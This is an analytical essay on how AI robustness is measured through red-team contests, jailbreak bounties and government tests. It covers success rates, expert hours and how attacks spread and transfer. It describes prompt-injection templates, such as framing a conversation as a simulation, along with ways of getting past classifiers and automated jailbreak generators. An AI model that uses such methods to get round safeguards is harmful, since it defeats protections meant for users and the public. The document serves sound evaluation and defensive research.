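Coverage is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Unlike the success rate, which indicates how much effort a break takes on average, coverage indicates how much of the agent's work is exposed. For example, a shop that uses Opus 4.5 only for refunds would want to know whether any of the 13 scenarios involved refunds.

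Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, an average of 324 per scenario, and about 60 succeeded. Of the 37 scenarios, 24 stayed unbroken, compared with the roughly 7 expected if every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success. The breaks were concentrated in a few scenarios, either because those were much easier or because participants gave them more attention.

The 24 unbroken scenarios may still be breakable. After 324 failed attempts, a scenario's true attack success rate could still be as high as 0.9%, which is above the model's overall average. Some of these scenarios probably received far fewer attempts, so their true rates could be even higher.

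Differences in the number of attempts per scenario also complicate a comparison with 2025, when coverage was 100% for every model. The strongest model in that contest received about 110,000 attempts, or 2,500 per scenario, nearly eight times as many as Opus 4.5. Models may well have improved since then, but attackers might have broken Opus 4.5 in many more scenarios if they had made as many attempts. The two contests also used different scenarios and defined a break differently.

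### Reading the cumulative curves

For each model, Dziemian and colleagues plot the running total of breaks against the number of attempts. The slope of such a curve is the break rate at that point in the contest:

- On a straight line, the next 1,000 attempts produce as many breaks as the last 1,000.
- A flattening curve means that breaks are getting rarer. The attackers may be running out of ideas or easy scenarios, or the best of them may have left.
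- A steepening curve means that breaks are getting more frequent. Someone may have found a better method, stronger attackers may have joined, or the organizers may have added easier scenarios.

The 13 curves are all roughly straight, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the ratio of breaks to attempts stayed about constant. This suggests that attackers did not run out of ideas within two weeks. Individual attackers may still have been learning, even though the overall ratio did not rise.

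If new participants join a contest at a steady pace, and each makes 200 attempts and succeeds in 1% of the first hundred and 3% of the second, the pooled success rate stays at 2% once the contest is under way, because half of all attempts come from people in their first hundred and half from people in their second. The curve is straight even though every participant's success rate triples.

Participants could also choose their targets. Someone who finishes the easy scenarios and moves on to hard ones may become much more skilled while keeping the same success rate. A pooled curve does not show either effect.

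The curves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL 235B, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 and SecAlign 70B, a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, show sudden rises that Dziemian and colleagues attribute to reused attacks. Their explanation is plausible, but the scenarios came in two waves, and an easier second wave could also have caused the rises. Plotting the breaks by date would help distinguish the two explanations, because new scenarios would affect every model on the same day, while a reused attack template would affect each model when people started using it there.

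SecAlign's curve is also flat in the middle of the contest because a technical fault made the model temporarily unavailable, not because the model withstood attacks. Failed calls presumably still counted as attempts.

### Models that joined late

GPT-5.1 entered the 2026 contest at the start of the second wave, so its success rate and coverage come only from people who could already have practiced on other models. It also received fewer attempts than any other model, which tends to lower coverage. These two effects work in opposite directions, and its totals can't be compared directly with those of models available from the beginning.

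Two models, o3 and one known only as Orion, were added near the end of the 2025 competition. They received about 14,000 and 35,000 attempts respectively, while each of the others received between 57,000 and 119,000. Attacks on o3 succeeded 2.50% of the time, the sixth-lowest rate. The organizers suspect that experienced attackers inflated that figure, in which case o3 should have ranked better. Counting only attempts made after o3 was added would make the comparison fairer.

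### A few people produced most of the breaks

Five participants in the 2025 contest tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models and had no targets left that counted. Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The top ten participants had 8,955 unique breaks in total, at least 14% of all those in the contest, though they were only about 0.5% of the participants.

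The top five attackers had a failure rate of zero on nearly every model. The difference between a 1.5% and a 6.5% success rate affected how long they needed, but didn't stop them from breaking the model.

Activity was even more concentrated in 2026. The top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the breaks. The 50 most active averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, while everyone else averaged about 80. If the same 50 people led on both measures, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the others and got more breaks because they made more attempts. But Dziemian and colleagues may have ranked people separately for each measure, so the two groups of 50 could differ.

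A few people made most of the attempts, so the published success rates are less certain than they look. For tool-using agents, Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow is only justified if the attempts are independent. Resampling whole participants would widen it.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that most models had 130 to 160 attackers each, and that attacks did not succeed more often against models with more attackers. This makes it less likely that the ranking merely reflects popularity, but the few most productive attackers may still have preferred certain models.

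A large number of breaks may also contain few distinct attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more prompt injections made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. For developers who plan to train a model on contest data, the number of different methods matters more than the number of breaks.

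Because so few people do most of the attacking, a small group of paid experts is a better substitute for a crowd than it seems. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defense that shows untrusted text to the model as an image. For this study, seven experts spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 (13%) beat at least one model. That rate is not comparable with the contests' rates because each strategy could succeed against any of several models and had two ways of reaching them.

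### Contests and tests in late 2026

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with an indirect prompt injection competition that offered $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until November 2. As of December 1, Gray Swan's *Latest News* listed no write-up of the competition. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalls that clever participants in the first contest, in 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A falling break rate could therefore partly reflect weaker competition among attackers.

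In a later round, which ran from November 16 to 27, success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The last column below uses the totals listed with these results, which appear to cover only that round.

| | March–April 2025 | Published March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
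| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million chats | 271,588 chats | 5.7 million messages |
| Breaks | 62,137 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Overall success rate | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Lowest and highest model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% | 0.3% and 11.4% |

The overall rates are not directly comparable because their units differ, though they look almost unchanged over 20 months. The November round counts every message as an attempt, and a chat can contain many messages, so the round's rate per chat would be higher than 2.8%. The overall rate also depends on which models the organizers include, and weak models raise it. The gap between the best and worst models has widened each time, so the choice of model matters more than it did in 2025.

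In November, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved a break, and the other 74% failed throughout the contest. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. Even GPT-6.1 Terra, with a break rate of 0.3%, would have been broken more than 600 times in 12 days if it received an average share of the messages.

Recent models look more secure in tests that use stored attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack broke Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the Gray Swan test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced the benchmark from the 2025 contest because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on it. Both models faced the same test, so the improvement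 is probably real. Still, people who could adapt their attacks to Opus 5 for several weeks would probably succeed more than 2% of the time.

In an open challenge described by Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to manipulate an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, still advises against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The participants averaged only three attempts each, whereas the 50 most active people in Gray Swan's 2026 contest averaged nearly 4,800.

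## Expert hours in bug bounties and government tests

In Gray Swan's contests, an attack counted as a break if it caused one forbidden action. Developers who worry about chemical or biological weapons usually ask attackers for a universal jailbreak instead, and they measure the effort in hours. Anthropic has published detailed figures on attackers' hours from several rounds of attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters on a model's input and output. Anthropic trains these filters on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

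### Why a universal jailbreak is hard to find

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) counts a method as a universal jailbreak only if it reliably gets detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. The standard is this strict because an untrained person couldn't check the answers.

In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, a universal attack had to get answers to all ten questions. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question but only four on the hardest, so at most four could have been universal.

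An attacker also needs good answers, and getting past a filter can make them worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks that split up the request and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a difficult science test without them, 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker may have to spend many hours looking for a disguise that gets past the filters without making the answers worse.

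Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty was only for universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. The objection is fair when a single answer does harm. Anthropic also recorded partial successes, so readers can apply a looser standard.

### Turning usage logs into hours

Participants in a bounty work at home and nobody times them, so Sharma and colleagues estimated their hours. They divided the calendar into equal intervals, counted a participant as active in any interval with at least one message, and multiplied the number of active intervals by the interval length.

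The result depends heavily on the length of the interval. Someone who sends messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:50 is counted as working for half an hour with 15-minute intervals and a full hour with one-hour intervals.

To choose the interval length, Sharma and colleagues asked participants how long they had worked and received 69 answers. They picked the interval that made the logs best match the reported total. This method gave an estimate of 4,720 hours for the whole bounty, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually cites is the low end of this range.

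The range is wide because an interval fitted to some respondents often predicted the others' hours badly. Ordinary resampling understated this error so much that Sharma and colleagues had to use its 99.9% range to cover the true total 90% of the time. Respondents may also have overstated their hours, in which case the whole range is too high. Scripted messages matter less, since excluding messages sent too fast for a human changed the estimate by under 150 hours.

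### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The bounty lasted two months and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

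Sharma and colleagues graded answers against a checklist of key facts, drawn from the answers that a model without safeguards gave to the same questions. An attacker's answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model did on average. For most of the bounty, participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once.

Participants sent 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six with all their reports combined. Even these figures may overstate the attackers' success, because participants had found ways to satisfy the checklist, and many high-scoring answers contained the right keywords but no usable instructions.

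One other report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this report because the classifier had worked correctly. A real attacker wouldn't care about the difference, so estimates of how long a complete system lasts should count such faults.

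The bound for a run of failures also applies to hours, if the chance of a break per hour stays constant. With no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,600 hours of similar work. If the actual hours were at the low end of the estimate, the rate could be as high as one per 1,100.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

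Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' messages against different combinations of layers:

| Layers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusal, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

Trained refusal seems to add almost nothing here, but participants wrote these messages to get past all the defenses together. Many reworded the questions so much that even the unguarded model rarely gave a harmful answer. People attacking trained refusal alone would have asked more directly, and it might have stopped a larger share of their messages.

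### The public demonstration of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could attack a version of the classifiers online. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account of the demonstration, gives most of the figures in the last column.

| | First bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Attackers | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to all |
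| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission | Automatic grader |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| People who passed every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. It called another's method borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and change the method for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question but had no single method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

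The defense was probably much weaker than the one in the first bounty. After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues built a version with cheaper classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic doesn't say which configuration it used in the demonstration, but the focus on chemical weapons matches this improved version. If so, the prototype's success in the first bounty is little evidence that a version practical enough to use would hold up, and the universal jailbreak in February doesn't show that the prototype would have failed too.

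Attackers in the demonstration also got more help than real attackers would. The grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone actually making a poison would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update a real product after seeing suspicious traffic.

How long the first full pass took is uncertain. The Decoder (2025) quotes Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announcing it on February 9, after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. Anthropic's final account gives nearly the same totals for the whole week, so 3,700 hours can't be an exact measure of the effort before the first full pass. The universal jailbreak came later.

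The reported number of attackers may also be too low. A chart in Anthropic's account shows that 339 people passed the first question, which is also the total number of participants it reports. That total presumably leaves out anyone who tried the first question and failed. Of the 339, 98.8% failed to pass all eight questions, and the failure rate would be higher if everyone who tried were counted.

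Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentioned a "bug bounty program" in which attackers found one universal jailbreak. This must refer to the demonstration, since the first bounty produced none.

### The successor of January 2026

The original design's output filter read the model's reply without the user's message, so attackers could have the model reply in a code that looked harmless on its own. They could also split a request into innocent-looking pieces that the input filter missed.

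Cunningham and colleagues changed the layers in three steps. They first replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the message that prompted it. They then added an initial classifier that uses less compute, checks all traffic, and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe does this first check. A probe is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity, so it takes almost no compute to run. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final decision combines its score with that of the larger classifier.

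The probe and the classifier made different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers did, but Gandalf's checker seemed to share the chatbot's weaknesses.

Cunningham and colleagues invited attackers to test each version. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got past the defense on more than five of eight questions.

| | Two filters | Exchange classifier | Two stages | Final version |
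|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries by attackers | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 | None in full detail | 0 |
| Finders' own hours | 27, average for the four | 100, for the one | 33, average for all five | 30, for the only one |
| Added computing cost, two filters = 100 | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
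| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in extra computation. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version.

The final version also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but this rests on a single discovery. If the final version were exactly as strong as the old pair of filters, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 about 15% of the time. The evidence is better for the three newer versions combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in almost a million queries. If they were no better than the old filters, at least 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities would be in the old ones only about 4% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The data support the change to exchange classifiers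 fairly well, but they don't show which of the newer versions is strongest.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% rate from early 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own copy of the old design. The two intermediate versions refused less often than the final one.

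### Why the rounds can't form a single trend

The rules changed between the first bounty and these later rounds, and again during them. The number of questions fell from ten to eight, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight before testing the two-stage version. They also gave participants the old questions with their checklists, which improved the quality of submissions. Participants who reached "more than five of eight" in the last round were therefore better prepared, and answered some different questions, compared with those who did so in the first.

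The top payment also rose, from $15,000 to between $25,000 and $35,000, which should attract more skilled people. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a $25,000 prize for universal jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used with the old pair of filters in the table. For the last two versions, Cunningham and colleagues paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. A participant whose attack worked on six questions might have kept improving it or left it unreported, and either choice would lower the count of vulnerabilities.

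The guarded model changed three times, counting the first bounty. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the classifiers determine most of the system's strength.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated 1,736 hours for the final version from logs with five-minute intervals. For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues had fitted the interval to people's own reports. Nobody has applied one method to both, so we can't conclude that attackers put in 37% as much work as in the first bounty.

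### Experts at the UK AI Security Institute

Government testers measure something closer to one attacker's own time. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its staff found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The first took ten minutes and the second more than seven hours. The second required staff to invent a new attack, and they expect that a novice would need far longer.

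The institute doesn't name the systems, so the roughly 40-fold increase may not describe one developer's progress. Davies gives other comparisons that show how much the choice of system and subject matters:

| What differed | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, among the latest models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Subject, for the same model | About 10 minutes, other harmful requests | About 5 hours, biological misuse |

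A tenfold difference between providers at the same time could account for much of the 40-fold change over six months. The difference between subjects is even larger. Developers concentrate their extra filters on biological weapons, so a test on that subject is weak evidence about requests the filters don't cover. The institute found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

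Access matters most when a developer releases the model's files. Anyone who has them can switch off the filters and, with little effort, remove the model's trained tendency to refuse requests. The developer can't fix copies that others already have. The institute broke such models about as quickly as the less protected commercial ones.

Each of these figures is also a single time from a skilled team. If a team needs seven hours on average and its chance of success is the same in every hour, it will still finish within three and a half hours about 39% of the time. A change from five hours to seven could therefore easily be luck, although a change from ten minutes to seven hours is harder to explain that way.

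The Star reported in May 2026 that the team took six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is much longer than the ten minutes Davies quotes for requests outside biology, so OpenAI may have extended its stronger protection to hacking. But The Star doesn't name the version or say whether the attack was universal, and hacking tips may be easier or harder to obtain than the biological answers in the earlier tests.

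### Fable 5 and the bounties of 2026

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 in the same way before its release in June 2026. SecurityWeek reports that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff together spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch and found none either.

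On its own, the bounty is weaker evidence than the first one. It produced no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, but the true rate could still be as high as one per 330 hours of similar work. The larger total would give a tighter bound, but it combines hours from government experts, contractors and employees, who probably differ a lot in skill.

Narrower successes were easier to achieve. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the successful ones came from programs that adapted to the model's replies. The study counted single answers obtained by scripts, so its results don't contradict those of the bounty.

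Anthropic also disputed a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that the company examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs came from other sources, while the rest contained only general information that was already public. A checklist like the one in the bounties would help settle such disputes if someone other than the developer applied it.

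The next release made a cleaner experiment possible because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If Anthropic randomly assigned trusted experts to one or the other and gave them the same questions, the difference in hours would measure how much time the extra safeguards add.

### What a crowd spends and what one expert needs

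In the test of the final classifiers, the attackers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it reported 30 hours of work. A developer who took the group total as the time an expert needs would overestimate it by a factor of almost 60.

The February demonstration has a similar gap between the total hours and the winning team's hours. Participants spent 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak. The two-person team that won the prize for it could have worked at most 336 hours during the seven-day demonstration, even without sleep.

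The crowd's total hours depend on who else takes part. Suppose one expert needs 30 hours to break a defense and 100 beginners each give up after 17, for a total of 1,730 hours for one break. If another 100 beginners join and do the same, the total rises to 3,430 hours, so the defense appears nearly twice as strong although the expert still needs 30. A company could therefore improve its published figure by advertising the bounty more widely.

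Dividing the total by the number of participants doesn't help either. In the first bounty, 4,720 hours among 183 active people comes to about 26 hours each, which measures how long people kept trying. This average also makes the lack of a universal jailbreak less impressive, because in the later rounds the successful universal attacks took 27 hours on average against the old filters and 100 against the exchange classifier. Many participants in the first bounty may have stopped before such attacks start to succeed.

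The finder's 30 hours can mislead in the other direction. Like attacks per exploit, the figure leaves out everyone who failed, and some equally skilled people may have spent 60 hours without finding anything. Finders also report their own hours, while the crowd's hours come from logs, so the ratio between the two isn't exact. The shortest time to a discovery is an even less reliable measure of a system's strength. Cunningham and colleagues note that the final version had the longest minimum, 30 hours. But that version had only one discovery, and a system with 13 discoveries has 13 chances to produce a short time.

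Both measures miss attackers who don't join the bounty. Participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding an attack that got it to answer every question in full detail. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a separate project in which government testers built a system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. An expert with such tools can get much further in an hour than a typical bounty participant.

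The crowd's hours per break help predict what a similar crowd would achieve, for example if the developer repeated the bounty with twice as many people. To assess the threat from one determined expert, the developer needs the hours of every skilled attacker, including those who failed. An analyst could use these to plot a survival curve in hours and estimate how many experts would break the defense within 30 or 100 hours. Anthropic presumably has most of the necessary data, since its logs record each participant's activity and the reports record who succeeded. Publishing each anonymous participant's hours and results would be more useful than publishing any of the totals, and would reveal no attacks.

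## How a working attack spreads and how quickly defenders respond

The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final classifiers reported 30 hours of work. Most of such an effort goes into trying ideas that fail, rewording, and working out what the defense reacts to. Anyone who gets the finished method can skip those steps, so the second break usually takes much less work than the first.

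How much effort a shared attack saves the second attacker depends on what they want. If a visitor posts the message that got the shop's discount code, another visitor can paste it in unchanged. Someone who wants a refund instead has to adapt the message, and someone attacking another shop may face a different model. Attackers can also automate the adapting with a program that learns from earlier successes.

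### Reusing one template on many tasks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes most of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest as specific to one scenario and one model. To find the exceptions, the organizers turned each successful single-message attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They then linked attacks that had nearly matching embeddings but targeted different scenarios. Each group of linked attacks consists of variations on one template.

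An attacker could reuse one such template just by swapping in a new harmful request. A single message of this kind broke Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of the scenarios, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%.

Dziemian and colleagues searched the attacks from the later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in a similar way. The largest family they found contains 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Its template presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, so the planted text seems to have authority over the agent. The attacker changed little more than a sentence or a few words between scenarios.

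All 63 attacks came from one participant, so this family is evidence of reuse, not sharing. Only one family had several contributors. Its 19 attacks came from nine people and worked in three scenarios. Those nine people may not have copied each other, since they could all have known the same older technique.

### Moving an attack to another model

An attack transfers if it was found on one model or defense and also works against another. After both contests, Gray Swan measured transfer by running stored successful attacks against other models.

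In the spring contest, attacks that broke the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. Attacks saved from the contest also broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been included in it. Attackers can therefore already have working attacks against a new model on the day it is released.

After the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once in its original scenario on all 13 contest models and two others. (Models that can't process images skipped the scenarios that needed them.)

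| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a weakness that many models share, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. This may be right, but the contest could have produced the same pattern in other ways. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those scenarios may be easy to break on every model. Participants could also have developed an attack on weaker models before trying it on Opus, which would explain why it worked on those models too. Comparing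 attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenarios would control for scenario difficulty. The top row is also based on only 44 attacks.

The results still allow a rough estimate of how much effort attackers save by borrowing attacks that broke other models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 1,200 of the stored attacks (45%) worked. At most 369 of the stored attacks had originally broken Gemini itself (nine in each of 41 scenarios). Even if all 369 worked again, at least 36% of the attacks from other models also worked, compared with 8.5% of all attempts during the contest. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker with borrowed attacks would need about three attempts on average instead of twelve.

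Borrowing attacks helps less against Opus. About 67 of the stored attacks (2.5%) worked, but between 22 and 44 of these had already worked against Opus. Borrowed attacks therefore succeeded between 0.9% and 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for attacks in the contest. With borrowing, an attacker would need an average of 60 to 110 attempts per success, instead of 200.

The 95 attacks that Gray Swan published all worked on Qwen, but none worked on any closed model. A company that tests its own closed model with these attacks and finds that none succeed has therefore learned very little about the attackers it should worry about.

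Replacing the model also makes old attacks less effective. The stored attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, while borrowed attacks succeeded at least 36% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Attacks that fail on their own source model

Many stored attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model each attack had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

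These failures could have happened even if nobody had fixed the models, because the contest kept the attacks that happened to succeed. An attack that works one time in ten can enter the collection after one lucky run and then fail on most later attempts.

A copied attack can fail for the person who copied it, but they can try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, it takes two attempts on average. Unreliability causes more trouble for the defender, who may try a reported attack once, see it fail, and wrongly close the report.

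### How public jailbreaks circulate and how long they last

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that people who find jailbreaks often publish them on the social network X. They attribute this partly to the limits of developers' own reporting programs. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to discuss their findings, even after a fix. Other large developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws.

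Jailbreaking methods also spread among people who intend harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

It is hard to find out how long a public jailbreak keeps working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that outsiders can't see how quickly companies respond, and they propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish how long companies take to fix each model. For now the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that jailbreak methods keep working much longer than individual prompts.

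Timm and colleagues expected this when they rebuilt published attacks instead of copying them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research in which one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Public techniques were still useful in combination in 2026, at least against models from developers that had done less to counter them.

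The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena found something similar. Promises of reward and threats of punishment were among its three most successful strategies, although researchers had discussed such persuasion at length by 2024. Attempts that used them succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The method still worked occasionally despite the publicity, but it gave attackers no great advantage.

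A simple, direct way to measure how quickly defenders respond would be to run a fixed set of public jailbreaks against each major model several times a day and record when each jailbreak stops working. The set would have to include jailbreaks chosen on the day they appeared, because the old ones people still talk about are mostly the ones that kept working.

The legal agreements also affect how far a fix spreads. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that someone who reports a jailbreak through one company's bounty may not be allowed to tell other companies whose models it also breaks. This is worrying because, according to the transfer results, an attack that beats the best-protected model is the most likely to work elsewhere. Anthropic's newer program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly permits reports to other affected companies. Several large developers have also agreed to share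 information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but how much they use it isn't public.

### Training automated attackers on human attacks

Contest attacks can remain useful to attackers after developers fix the weaknesses they exploited, because a program can learn from the attacks. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on a range of strategies, including techniques that people used in its contests.

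*Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with Shade that the company Reflection commissioned before releasing its first open model. Shade had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. It broke the model in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios. On hacking, influence operations, general harmful content and indirect prompt injection, its attempts rarely succeeded, but it found at least one working attack in most scenarios.

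An attack that works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 independent attempts. A model can therefore seem well protected to someone who looks only at the attack success rate, even though an attacker who can make 200 attempts would usually succeed.

Reflection also tested prompt injection with one fixed message, which succeeded in 3.1% of cases on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. Shade succeeded in most scenarios, but the results can't be compared directly because the scenarios differed and Shade had many attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained Shade's prompt injection attacker against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might do even better.

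Other automated attackers need less to start with. Government testers working with Anthropic built a system that improved a weak jailbreak until it was universal. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Programs like these reduce the human hours needed to break a defense, so defenses that held up well against people working by hand may not last as long in the future.

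Developers can use the same programs to check their fixes and to collect attacks for training models. Reflection trained on attacks that outside contractors found in 1,500 hours of testing. If the same testers then have less success, the model may only have learned to resist their particular attacks, so the next round needs some new testers.

### From a report to a fix

OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview describes the company's response to a reported jailbreak as reproducing it, mitigating it and testing again. Each step can take time. Someone first has to pick out the serious reports, which two British government bodies warn can be a significant burden, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Engineers then have to reproduce the attack, change the defense, check that old attacks still fail, and ask people to attack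 the new version.

Developers rarely publish dates for these steps. The few available cases measure different parts of the process:

| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | From report to fix | Within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Repeated rounds of attack and repair | About three months |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | From export controls to their removal, with a new classifier ready | 18 days |
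| xAI, reported October 2025 | From report to any personal reply | No reply by August 2026 |

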